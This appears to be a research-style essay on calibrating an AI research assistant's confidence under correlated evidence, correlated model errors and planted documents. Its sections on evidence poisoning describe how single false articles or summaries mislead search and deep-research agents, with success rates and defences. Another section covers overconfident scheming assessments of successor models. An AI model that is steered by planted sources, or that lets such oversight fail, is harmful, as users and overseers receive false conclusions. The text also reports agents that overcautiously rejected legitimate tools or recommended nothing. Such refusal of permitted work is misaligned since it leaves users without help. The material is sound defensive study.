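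The safest approach for an assistant is to identify shared origins and weigh the evidence in separate steps. It can ask a strong model which passages share an origin, a task GPT-5.5 did well, and then use the answer in a formula such as Wu's. If a model also has to do the weighing, the prompt should include one record per origin, along with each record's reliability.

Suppose nine of the twelve passages in the running example are copies of one press release, and the other three are independent. The prompt should then contain four records, and the right probability is 36%. A model that counts records would move towards 94% if it saw all twelve passages separately, and towards 14% if the software had merged them into one record.

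## Whether agreement between models should raise confidence

Agreement between models is itself a correlated signal, because models can make the same mistake even when they read different documents. Copies of one model have had the same training, and models from different developers have probably learned from much of the same text. This matters when a research assistant runs a question several times, divides the reading among sub-agents or asks another model to review a draft, and then treats agreement as a reason for more confidence. Giving a model one record per origin stops it from counting a document twice, but it doesn't make the models' errors independent.

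### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that when a group chooses between two answers by majority vote, a larger group is more likely to be right if the voters are independent and each has the same probability, above 50%, of being right. The group's probability of being right approaches 100% as it grows. Nine independent voters who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 98% of the time.

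The theorem works because the share of correct votes becomes more predictable as voters are added. If $n$ voters are each right with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between one voter being right and another being right, that share has the variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,[1+(n-1)\rho]$$

If voters are independent and each is right with probability $p$ above one half, the share who are right settles at $p$ as their number $n$ grows, so the majority is right. But if each pair of voters has correlation $\rho$, the variance of that share never falls below $\rho\,p(1-p)$. For $p=0.8$ and $\rho=0.39$, the standard deviation is 27 percentage points with nine voters and still 25 with infinitely many. The majority is therefore wrong on some questions, even with many more voters.

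Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate how often this happens in a simple model. Each voter's judgement has a component that all voters share and a private component. A larger committee averages out only the private one. If $\lambda$ is the correlation between the underlying judgements and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an infinitely large majority is wrong with probability

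$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\right)$$

Li and Hai measured $\lambda$ values of about 0.6 between open models from different families. For voters who are right 80% of the time, this means their errors have a correlation of about 0.37. An infinite committee of such voters would be wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter and 2% for nine independent ones.

Philosophers who study voting have long known about this weakness. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are more likely to be right than small groups but are still fallible.

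### How often models err together

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions. Each question asked whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the effective-number formula, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more similarly correlated models could never raise the total above 2.6.

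The majority vote of the nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the questions, while models with the same error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other question sets the best model beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

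Ambiguous questions could explain some of this, because the models might reasonably disagree with most people. But on questions where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three question sets. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

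*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found shared errors across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. This may be partly due to the questions, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. Whatever the cause, agreement between models is weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent.

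On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, having the same developer raised the rate of shared wrong answers by about seven percentage points, and having the same base architecture by about eight. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after adjusting for developer and architecture. This matters for assistants that use one model to review another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The grades were often inflated more for models from the grader's own developer.

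Models from different developers can also make correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than others, and the three most correlated pairs each consisted of models from different developers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of about 0.07 with those of frontier models.

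These averages allow a rough estimate of how informative a second opinion is. Suppose a frontier model's answer has a 92% chance of being right, and a second model then judges the same question.

| Second model | First answer right if they agree | First answer right if they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate, independent errors | 99% | 50% |
| Another frontier model | 95% | 50% |
| Small open model | 94% | 87% |

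Agreement from another frontier model raises confidence by three points instead of seven. Agreement from the small model raises it almost as much, because its errors are less correlated with the first model's. But disagreement between two frontier models is a much stronger warning, and an assistant misses that information if it uses a second model only to confirm its answers.

### Running the same model again

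Repeated runs of one model are usually even more alike. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four kinds of task, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They ran each model three times with some randomness in its answers. The median correlation between two runs' judgements was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs barely changed the results.

To test his estimate of 0.719 for the correlation between one model's reading errors, Bara used it to predict how much averaging would help on new memos about 300 other invented companies, whose revenues were around 500 units. The typical error was about 96 units for one reading and 87 for the average of 32 readings of the same memo, as the estimate predicted. If the reading errors had been independent, averaging would have cut the error to about 52. Reading different memos helped far more than rereading the same one. Combining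 16 readings by the same model, each of a different memo, reduced the error to about 23.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, explain why adding runs stops helping. For a given question, separate runs of a model are independent draws from that model's distribution of answers. More runs therefore identify its most common answer with increasing certainty, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives the same wrong answer in 60% of its runs, a majority vote over a thousand runs will almost certainly select it.

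In one set of tests, 13 open models had to answer before explaining. On school mathematics problems, a single run was right 34.3% of the time and a vote among five runs was right 34.1% of the time, although at least one of 30 runs was right on 54.4% of the problems. When the models estimated unknown quantities in areas such as physics and geography, about 87% of the squared error came from biases that all runs of a model shared. Averaging reduced the error by only about 6%.

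Voting does better in other settings. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models reasoning step by step averaged 48.6% on four sets of questions with one run and 53.2% with a vote over several. This gain shows that a model's common answers were right more often than its rare ones, so the share of runs that agree is some evidence of accuracy. The result probably differs from the previous one because long reasoning can go wrong in many places. If one run makes an arithmetic error and another misreads a condition, their wrong answers will differ and the right answer can win the vote. But the runs will agree on an error if the model has learned something false or if every run reads the same misleading page.

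The share of runs that agree is therefore a useful input to a confidence estimate, but an assistant should not report it as a probability. If nine of ten runs give the same answer, the assistant's confidence should match how often answers with that much agreement have proved true on similar questions. In the running example, five runs might read the same twelve passages and all arrive at 24%. This would suggest that the calculation is stable, but the probability of the claim would still be 24%.

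### When agreement between different models helps

Kohli's panel also provides evidence in favour of agreement. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% when at least one dissented. Unanimity raised the odds that the panel's answer was right from about 2.6 to 1 to 10 to 1, a likelihood ratio of 3.9. That is a little more than three of the weak signals in the running example would supply if they were independent. The mistake would be to treat unanimity as near proof. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that $K$ unanimous advisers are right if they are independent and right with probability $p$ on a question with two possible answers:

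$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^K}$$

If nine advisers are each right 68% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous verdict has a 99.9% chance of being right. Kohli's more detailed calculation, which also assumes independence but allows for three possible answers, puts the error rate of unanimous verdicts at about 0.02%. The observed error rate was 9.1%, hundreds of times higher.

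Models can also differ in which questions they answer correctly. In Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), *Wavering Oracles*, seven older models answered 555 multiple-choice questions, and at least one was right on 99.8% of them. A simple vote got 88.6%, below the best model's 95.3%. Weighting each model by its record on other questions in the same field raised accuracy to 96.2%. Most of the improvement over the simple vote therefore came from identifying the more reliable models, since weighting beat the best model alone by less than one point.

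The effective number of votes doesn't show which panel will be most accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83 and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On a set of questions about safe responses, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three. Adding weaker but different models seems to help most when the strong ones make many mistakes.

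A group of models can also fail together even when the average correlation across the panel is low. Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that one group of judges was often wrong on the same questions. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent, but large majorities became less reliable. An assistant's developers therefore need to check which models fail together, and on which questions, as well as the average correlation.

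Examining a disagreement is often better than counting votes. Yang and colleagues built a system that finds the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and has another model compare the evidence for each branch. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the system recovered the right answer on 65% of school mathematics problems and 82% of competition problems. Across all problems, the gain over majority voting was about three percentage points, and the method can't help when every agent makes the same mistake.

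### Judging whether a new AI system is safe

Shared errors could do the most harm when AI systems produce both the evidence and the summary. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe such a case in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). AI agents study whether a more capable successor is safe to deploy, and people or other agents combine the studies into an overall estimate of the probability that the successor is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The researchers argue that this estimate could be badly overconfident even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone and every study is correct within its stated uncertainty.

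Its main example is a set of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. To illustrate how large the effect can be with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that the new system is scheming, and each of ten studies reports a test that a safe system always passes. If the shared theory is right, a scheming system passes each test half the time, independently of the others. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes every test.

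Each study can allow for this doubt and correctly report that a scheming system would pass its test 55% of the time. The error is multiplying the ten results as if the doubts were independent.

| Evidence | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| Before any test | 20% |
| Ten passes, treated as independent | 0.06% |
| Ten passes, discounted with the effective-number formula | 0.9% |
| Ten passes, calculated correctly | 2.5% |
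| Twenty passes on tests that share the theory | 2.4% |
| Ten passes, plus one on a test that doesn't need the theory | 1.2% |

Treating the studies as independent makes the risk look about 40 times smaller than it is. The correlation between a scheming system's results on any two tests is only 0.09, which an analyst could easily overlook. Even measuring it and applying the formula would understate the risk. Ten more studies of the same kind would barely change the answer, while one test that doesn't depend on the theory would halve the remaining risk.

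Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such dependence: the agents share weights and training, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions. Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others may show up only across a whole group of papers and not in any pair. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

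The paper argues, without measurements, that AI research will have these problems to a greater degree than human research does. Its concern about feedback is more convincing. In most fields, later results expose a mistaken consensus, but here the test of an overconfident assessment might be deploying a dangerous system. The empirical view would require developers to calibrate against a record of such outcomes, which they can't build up.

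The proposed remedies address how the evidence is combined. One is to map which studies depend on which assumptions, using a network of conditional probabilities. Another is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people can check closely. Simply asking an agent to pick the most important papers would leave fewer correlations to consider, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgement. The paper also suggests testing agents on sets of correlated events with known outcomes, to see whether they can combine such evidence before anyone relies on them to do so.

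## What confidence is justified when evidence may be planted

Planted evidence is material that someone has made or placed to lead an analyst to a chosen conclusion. Accidental copies are less of a problem because they still provide one genuine signal, which an assistant can count once. An adversary chooses which signals arrive and can supply twelve agreeing passages for a false claim as easily as for a true one, so the number of passages shows only how much work the adversary did. The adversary also has a reason to hide their common origin, which makes the detection methods described earlier less reliable.

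### Agreement that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show how agreement can lower confidence. A laboratory repeatedly tests whether the clay in a Roman pot is British. For most pots, the test is wrong 30% of the time, but 1% of pots come from makers who added the substance it detects, and those pots test positive 90% of the time, wherever they were made. The first five positive results make a British origin more likely. After that, each new one mostly makes it more likely that the pot is one of the 1%, and the probability of a British origin falls back towards its initial 50%.

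The same reasoning applies to the twelve weak signals. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one person controls all of them and makes them all support the claim, whether or not it is true. Otherwise the signals are independent and each is right 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio of $n$ agreeing signals is then

$$\frac{0.99\times 0.6^n+0.01}{0.99\times 0.4^n+0.01}$$

The 0.01 on each line is the probability of agreement through planting. It hardly matters when there are few signals, but honest agreement becomes rarer with each added signal. At twelve signals, the numerator is 0.0122 and the denominator is 0.0100, and planting accounts for most of both. The ratio peaks near 4.3 at five signals and falls to about 1.2 at twelve. The table shows the resulting probability of the claim, starting from the 10% prior.

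| Agreeing signals | No chance of control | 0.1% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 27% | 27% | 25% |
| 5 | 46% | 44% | 32% |
| 7 | 65% | 55% | 27% |
| 12 | 94% | 26% | 12% |
| 20 | over 99% | 10% | 10% |

After twelve agreeing signals, the probability that someone controls them rises from 1% to 98%. In the earlier calculation, a 1% chance that all the signals were copies gave the claim a probability of 18%. The claim's probability is lower here because planted signals carry no evidence.

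With a 1% chance of control, the decision-maker with the 25% threshold should act on three to seven agreeing signals, but not on eight or more. With a 0.1% chance, the likelihood ratio peaks near 11 at seven signals and is still 3.1 at twelve, which barely justifies acting on all twelve. Acting on all twelve is no longer justified once the chance of control exceeds about 0.11%, and hardly anyone could estimate that chance so precisely.

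These figures assume that people plant evidence for true claims as often as for false ones. If they plant it for 1% of false claims but only 0.1% of true ones, twelve agreeing signals lower the claim's probability to about 3%, which is less than it was before the search. The cautious view's range of 14% to 94% therefore doesn't account for deception.

The calculation also depends on one person controlling all the signals. If twelve unconnected people each had a 1% chance of planting one signal, the probability would be 93%, almost the same as with no planting. An assistant should therefore focus more on whether one person or organisation could have produced all the pages than on whether any single page is false.

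In this model, a single dissenting signal restores most of the confidence. If eleven of the twelve signals support the claim, its probability is about 86%, because the adversary always makes all twelve agree. Gunn and colleagues point to a similar idea in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him. Such a rule can expose a biased process, but it fails against an adversary who anticipates it and always leaves one dissenting signal. In that case, the claim's probability when eleven of the twelve signals support it is only 23%.

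A signal the adversary could not have influenced is more dependable, because its likelihood ratio applies in full even if all the other evidence is false. If there is a 1% chance that the adversary controls the other signals, adding a signal it could not have influenced that is right 60% of the time raises the probability from 12% to 17%. Adding a thirteenth agreeing signal that it could have influenced would instead lower the probability to 11%. A record beyond the adversary's influence that is right 90% of the time raises the probability from 12% to 55%, and one that is right 71% of the time is enough for the decision-maker to act. Which sources can be influenced depends on the adversary. A company may be able to fill the web with reviews of its product, but it can't easily change a court's register.

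### One false document among many true ones

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested how a single false article affects models' accuracy. They invented four worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models could not know the answers from training, and asked 587 questions ten times each. In one condition, they put a false article at the top of the first search results and left all the true articles available. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o's from 27.2% to 3.8%.

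The questions were of reasonable difficulty, since people using the same search tool got 98% of a sample of 50 right without the false article and 93% with it. The models were instructed to be sceptical and to compare sources, but GPT-5 made hardly any more tool calls when the false article was present (an average of 6.61, up from 6.45). One question asked for the maximum penalty under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure and only the planted one contradicted them, yet GPT-5 sometimes read several of the true articles and still gave the false figure.

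Stated confidence stayed high while accuracy fell sharply. On the question about the penalty, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and repeated its figure with 90% confidence. If it had stated 90% every time it faced a planted article, its Brier score would have been 0.78, about three times as bad as always stating 50%.

Planted evidence is a serious problem for the view that a good track record makes confidence trustworthy. If a company adjusted GPT-5's confidence to match its accuracy on ordinary searches, the model would report 65% confidence even when someone had planted an article and only 18% of its answers were right. If articles were planted for 1% of questions, overall accuracy would fall by only about half a percentage point, and the company might not notice.

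*DRNOISE* (2026) tests newer models on questions whose answers take more work to find. The agent must assemble each of 100 answers from ordinary business records. One question asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the answer, but no single document states it. The researchers then added one false summary that directly stated a wrong answer.

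| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on about 80% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. In a run that the researchers examined closely, it found at least one truthful record every time but stopped searching earlier, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It collected a complete set of records for 16 questions instead of 45.

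Planted evidence can mislead a research system even when it writes a long report, which has more room to mention conflicting evidence. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source research systems, each with three different models, on 100 report-writing tasks. Without planted material, no report endorsed a false conclusion as its own, but 54.7% did after the researchers added one misleading document.

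The models running these systems could recognise the documents as misleading. Zhu and colleagues had asked them and two other models to check each document with a search tool, and kept only those that all five classified as misleading. This resembles the drug-trial failure, where GPT-5.5 identified a shared trial when asked but ignored it when judging the evidence. The risk was greatest when the document arrived just before the final writing stage. Reports then adopted the false conclusion 85.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% when the document was there from the start.

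Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too much on the top search result, but they tested only that position. Zhu and colleagues' results make that explanation less likely, since adoption was 66.2% when the misleading material was near the top of the results and 64.5% when it was near the bottom. A document that answers the question directly may be persuasive wherever it appears.

### When several false sources agree

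If one false document is usually enough to mislead a system, more of them can't add much. Zhu and colleagues' open-source systems adopted the misleading claim in 58.3% of reports with five misleading documents, only slightly more often than with one. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated searches, where agents accepted a fabricated claim 88.1% of the time when one of the top ten results was fabricated and at least 98.0% of the time when five or more were.

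The number of false sources matters more when a single one often fails to mislead the system. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after one document and 54% after three. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with planted recommendations for products and services in health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models endorsed a planted recommendation more often when more distinct sources made it, but repeating the same source made no difference. False sources that look independent are therefore more dangerous than obvious copies. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents became worse at recognising false evidence when it seemed to have outside support.

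In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the planted recommendation in 31.4% of cases, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed dependent reports almost perfectly in Shao and colleagues' artificial worlds, but nobody in those worlds was trying to deceive them.

Seeding has also worked outside the laboratory, in one demonstration. In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer-protection report invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted many fake expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials online. According to Bi and colleagues, several chatbots then listed it among their top choices when people asked for recommendations. Because the investigators staged it, the case doesn't show how often companies or governments do this, or how well it works against products with genuine reviews.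 *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found none that had tested planted material from start to finish on a commercial research product.

### Checking claims against records

*DRNOISE* gives the best evidence for tracing claims to records. In the baseline run, GPT-5.4 answered 12 of the 100 questions correctly when the false summary was present. A general instruction to verify evidence raised that to 28. Two more specific instructions, which told the model to distinguish summaries from underlying records, raised it to 64 and 67. The researchers wrote those two instructions knowing what kind of document they had planted, so a general-purpose defence would probably achieve less.

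When the researchers put all the records in the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of 100 questions correctly with the false summary and all 100 without it. Once the model had the records, it could usually weigh them against the summary. An assistant should therefore keep searching until it finds the records behind an important claim, and if it can't find them, it should say so when it describes the evidence.

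Checking the finished report is less reliable. With one of the open-source systems, Zhu and colleagues tested an instruction to verify evidence throughout, a second agent that rechecked the report claim by claim, and both together. Without any defence, 60% to 76% of reports adopted the false conclusion, depending on the model. The instruction lowered this to 37–57%, and the second agent to 20–58%. Using both resulted in 15% for the best model but 62% for another, which was worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the misleading document again and accept it.

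Tracing also has a limit that better searching can't remove, because an adversary may forge the records too.

### Limiting what one origin can add

Counting each origin once also limits what an adversary can gain by repeating a false claim. The adversary then has to create sources that look separate, which may be easy on the web. A stricter version would count all sites whose owners the assistant can't identify as one origin.

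Suppose three of the twelve passages come from well-known, independent publishers and nine from unknown sites. The stricter rule counts four signals and gives 36%. If one person planted the nine, the correct confidence is 27%, so the rule limits the error to nine points. But if all twelve passages are honest and independent, the correct confidence is 94%, and the rule discards most of the evidence. It would also give small, honest websites little influence.

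Luo and colleagues tested a related defence, which labels claims that the assistant reached only by following up an idea from a single website, with an instruction not to let them decide the answer. They had agents compare invented products, so they knew which one was best, and planted pages promoting another. The table compares this defence with others, using the combined results of two models.

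| Defence | Best product chosen, nothing planted | Best product chosen, with planted pages | Planted product chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% |
| Screening pages for hidden instructions | 100% | 73.1% | 20.0% |
| Telling the agent to verify | 86.2% | 66.2% | 8.8% |
| Labelling single-source claims | 100% | 78.1% | 15.0% |

Labelling did no harm when nothing was planted, but it removed only a quarter of the successful manipulations. When two websites introduced the misleading idea, labelling barely lowered the rate of successful manipulation, from 18.8% to 17.5%. Screening for hidden instructions failed because the planted pages contained false claims in ordinary text, with no instructions to detect.

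### Stating a probability of deception

An assistant can also state how likely it thinks it is that someone controls the evidence. This puts a ceiling on its confidence. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that an adversary controls all the evidence and would produce exactly what the assistant sees, whether or not the claim is true. The evidence then has a probability of at most 1 if the claim is true and at least $\varepsilon$ if it is false, so

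$$\text{likelihood ratio}\le\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

If the chance $\varepsilon$ that an adversary controls all the evidence is 1%, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, no matter how much evidence there is or how strong it looks. A claim with a 10% prior can then reach at most 92%. To justify 99%, the assistant would need to put $\varepsilon$ below about 1 in 900 or find evidence the adversary can't control.

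Choosing $\varepsilon$ is the hard part. The tests described here don't show what it should be, because the researchers decided how often to plant documents. It should be higher if someone would profit from the conclusion and could easily produce all the evidence, as with a product recommendation based on unknown review sites. It should be much lower for a routine fact that many institutions recorded before anyone had a reason to lie about it.

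Since $\varepsilon$ is a judgement, the assistant should show how much depends on it. If all twelve passages seemed independent but one person could have written them all, it could write:

> The claim is very unlikely to be true, with a probability of about 12%. All twelve passages support it, but the estimate assumes a 1% chance that one person wrote them all. Without that possibility, the probability would be 94%. A supporting record that is right 90% of the time, and that this person could not have influenced, would raise the probability from 12% to about 55%.

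Allowing for deception changes the estimate much less when the assistant has already discounted signals that share an origin. The running example has one to four separate origins, and adding a 1% chance that someone controls them all lowers the estimate only from 24% to 22%, because the assistant was already treating so few signals as independent.

### What suspicion costs

An assistant that suspects deception everywhere may be useless, but a more trusting one can also fail badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every planted recommendation in Chen and colleagues' main test, but it also rejected OpenClaw, a legitimate agent framework, in 8 of 10 cases where nobody had planted anything. On similar questions, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted fabricated software add-ons for agents in nearly every case.

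Refusing to answer isn't a reliable sign of good judgement. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, with instructions to answer only from the text provided. The model refused every question when the text was irrelevant, although it could answer 84% of them correctly with no text. When the text contained false details, more than half of the answers that repeated one also said there wasn't enough information, so a refusal didn't mean that the model had rejected the falsehood.

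We can roughly estimate from Luo and colleagues' figures when general suspicion is worthwhile. Telling the agents to verify cut successful manipulation by more than half, but also made them miss the best product in 14% of ordinary cases, mostly because they recommended nothing. If 1% of questions involve planted evidence, the instruction is worth using only when choosing the planted product does at least 120 times as much harm as any other failure. If 10% do, the harm has to be about 13 times as great. The ratio could be that high for a medical treatment, but seldom for a fitness tracker.

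A calculated allowance for deception loses less accuracy because it changes the stated confidence only when the evidence fits the suspected deception. In the model with twelve weak signals, allowing a 1% chance that someone controls the signals changes nothing unless all twelve support the claim. Honest signals of this quality all do so in about one in 4,300 cases. If nobody ever planted evidence, the allowance would worsen the average Brier score by less than 0.0002.

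The objection is stronger when the genuine evidence is strong. Twelve independent signals that are each right 90% of the time will all support a true claim in 28% of cases. If all twelve support the claim but there is a 1% chance that an adversary controls them, an assistant should state 76% confidence, whereas it could be nearly certain if it could rule out planting. It can avoid much of this loss of confidence by looking for a source the adversary could not have influenced, which makes more sense than lowering its confidence in everything it reads.

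Such a check can greatly reduce the expected harm of a decision. On a scale where acting on a false claim does a harm of 1 and failing to act on a true one does a harm of 3, not acting has an expected harm of 0.36 when all twelve weak signals agree and there is a 1% chance that someone controls them. Consulting an outside record that is right 90% of the time, and acting only if it supports the claim, lowers the expected harm to 0.12.

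## How to audit confidence before a decision rests on it

Checking an outside record helps with one claim. Before decision-makers rely on an assistant's confidence more generally, someone can audit it by adding a copy of a report, removing an origin, planting a false document, and scoring past judgements against outcomes. People who disagree about how to calculate confidence can still accept all four tests. The Bayesian and cautious formulas both give a known copy no weight, a statement about the basis should change when an origin is removed, and supporters of the empirical view already want outcomes scored.

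### Adding a copy and removing an origin

The auditor needs documents of known origin, and the simplest way to get them is to write them. For the running example, the auditor writes nine copies of one press release and three independent passages, then gives the prior, the reliability and the origin of each passage in the prompt. The nine copies share one origin, so there are four origins in total, and the right answer is 36%.

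In the copy test, the auditor adds a tenth copy of the press release and runs the assistant again in a fresh session. The assistant's confidence should stay at 36%. If it rises, the assistant is double counting. But an assistant that ignored everything new would also pass, so the auditor should replace the copy with a new independent report and run the assistant again. This time, its confidence should rise to 46%.

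Shao and colleagues found both kinds of failure when they added new reports to their artificial worlds. Claude Haiku 5.5 responded 1.2 to 2.8 times as strongly as it should have. GPT-6 Luna's response was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a model like it could pass the copy test just because it reacts to almost nothing.

In the removal test, the auditor deletes every passage from one origin. Confidence should then fall by 0.41 in log-odds, the amount each of the four origins contributed. Deleting the press release and all its copies should have the same effect as deleting one independent passage. The test catches confidence that seems to depend on many sources but actually depends on one. The table compares the correct readings with those of two faulty assistants.

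| Change to the documents | Right answer | Assistant that counts every passage | Assistant that treats everything as one signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 94% | 14% |
| Add a tenth copy of the press release | 36% | 96% | 14% |
| Add a new independent report | 46% | 96% | 14% |
| Remove the press release and its copies | 27% | 27% | 14% |
| Remove one independent passage | 27% | 91% | 14% |

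When the auditor adds a copy, the assistant that counts every passage raises its confidence by only two percentage points, which is easy to miss. The auditor should compare log-odds instead, because they rise by 0.41, as much as for a real new report. The removal test shows the problem more clearly, because the assistant's confidence drops from 94% to 27% without the press release but only to 91% without an independent passage.

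Stated confidence also varies from run to run. If its standard deviation is five points, about six runs with the extra copy and six without are enough to detect a rise from 36% to 46%. Detecting a two-point change takes about 100 runs of each.

If an assistant fails, the auditor can find out why by repeating the tests without the origin labels. An assistant that passes with labels and fails without them can weigh shared origins but not detect them. The right answer is less exact without labels, because an assistant that can't tell whether the thirteenth passage is a copy may reasonably raise its confidence to somewhere between 36% and 46%.

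Neither test needs a known outcome, so an auditor can also run them on the actual documents behind a decision. In the example, the decision-maker with the 25% threshold should still act after removing any one origin, but not after removing two, because the probability then falls to 20%. Removing origins in pairs also helps when two origins mostly repeat each other, since removing either one may change little even if the conclusion depends on having at least one of them. The removal test would have exposed the dependence of the 2002 estimate on Iraq on Curveball.

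### Planting a false document in a sandbox

The sandbox is a closed collection of documents with its own search tool, so the auditor knows which statements are false. Shah and Ozgur have a good design, although newer models have replaced the ones they tested. They ran each question with and without one false article. Their search program always gave the same results for the same query, and they deleted the false article after each run so that it couldn't affect the next. To keep models from answering from memory, they first asked GPT-5 every question four times without documents and dropped the questions it got right at least twice. Claude Opus 4.1, which was not one of the models under test, graded all the answers.

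Confidence can reasonably fall in this test, because a contrary document that the assistant can't discredit is still evidence. One contradicting report of the usual quality should lower confidence from 36% to 27%. The assistant fails the test if its confidence stays high while its accuracy falls sharply.

If an assistant with GPT-5's accuracy in that experiment always stated 65%, the false article would worsen its Brier score from 0.23 to 0.37, which is worse than always stating 50%. Stating 18%, its accuracy with the false article, would improve the score to 0.15.

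The runs without a false document also show whether an assistant doubts everything. In one of Shah and Ozgur's examples, OpenAI's o1 made ten tool calls and then replied that the data were incomplete, although several articles contained the information it needed.

### Scoring past judgements against outcomes

The remaining test compares the assistant's stated confidence with what turned out to be true. It can catch errors that the other tests don't check for, such as a bad prior or an overestimate of how reliable the sources are, but it needs many judgements.

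Suppose the assistant has stated 95% for many claims, and the auditor wants to know whether 95% of them really are true or only 90%. Let $p_0$ be the stated rate and $p_1$ the worse rate that the auditor wants to detect. The required number of independent judgements with known outcomes is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly rejecting an accurate assistant to 5%, in a test that looks for errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the worse rate if it is the true one. For 95% and 90%, the top of the fraction is 0.68 and the bottom is 0.05, which gives 185 judgements. The auditor would then reject the stated 95% if 169 or fewer proved true.

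| Stated probability | True rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 185 |
| 99% | 98% | about 980 |
| 24% | 36% | 107 |
| 24% | 30% | 415 |

Large errors show up much sooner. Roughly 30 judgements are enough to tell a stated 95% from a true rate of 80%.

These numbers assume that the judgements are independent. If they come in groups of ten on the same topic, with a correlation of 0.3 in correctness within each group, the auditor needs 3.7 times as many, or about 685 instead of 185. A weak correlation across all the judgements is worse. If a blind spot in the model gave every pair a correlation of just 0.01, any number of judgements would give no more information than 100 independent ones.

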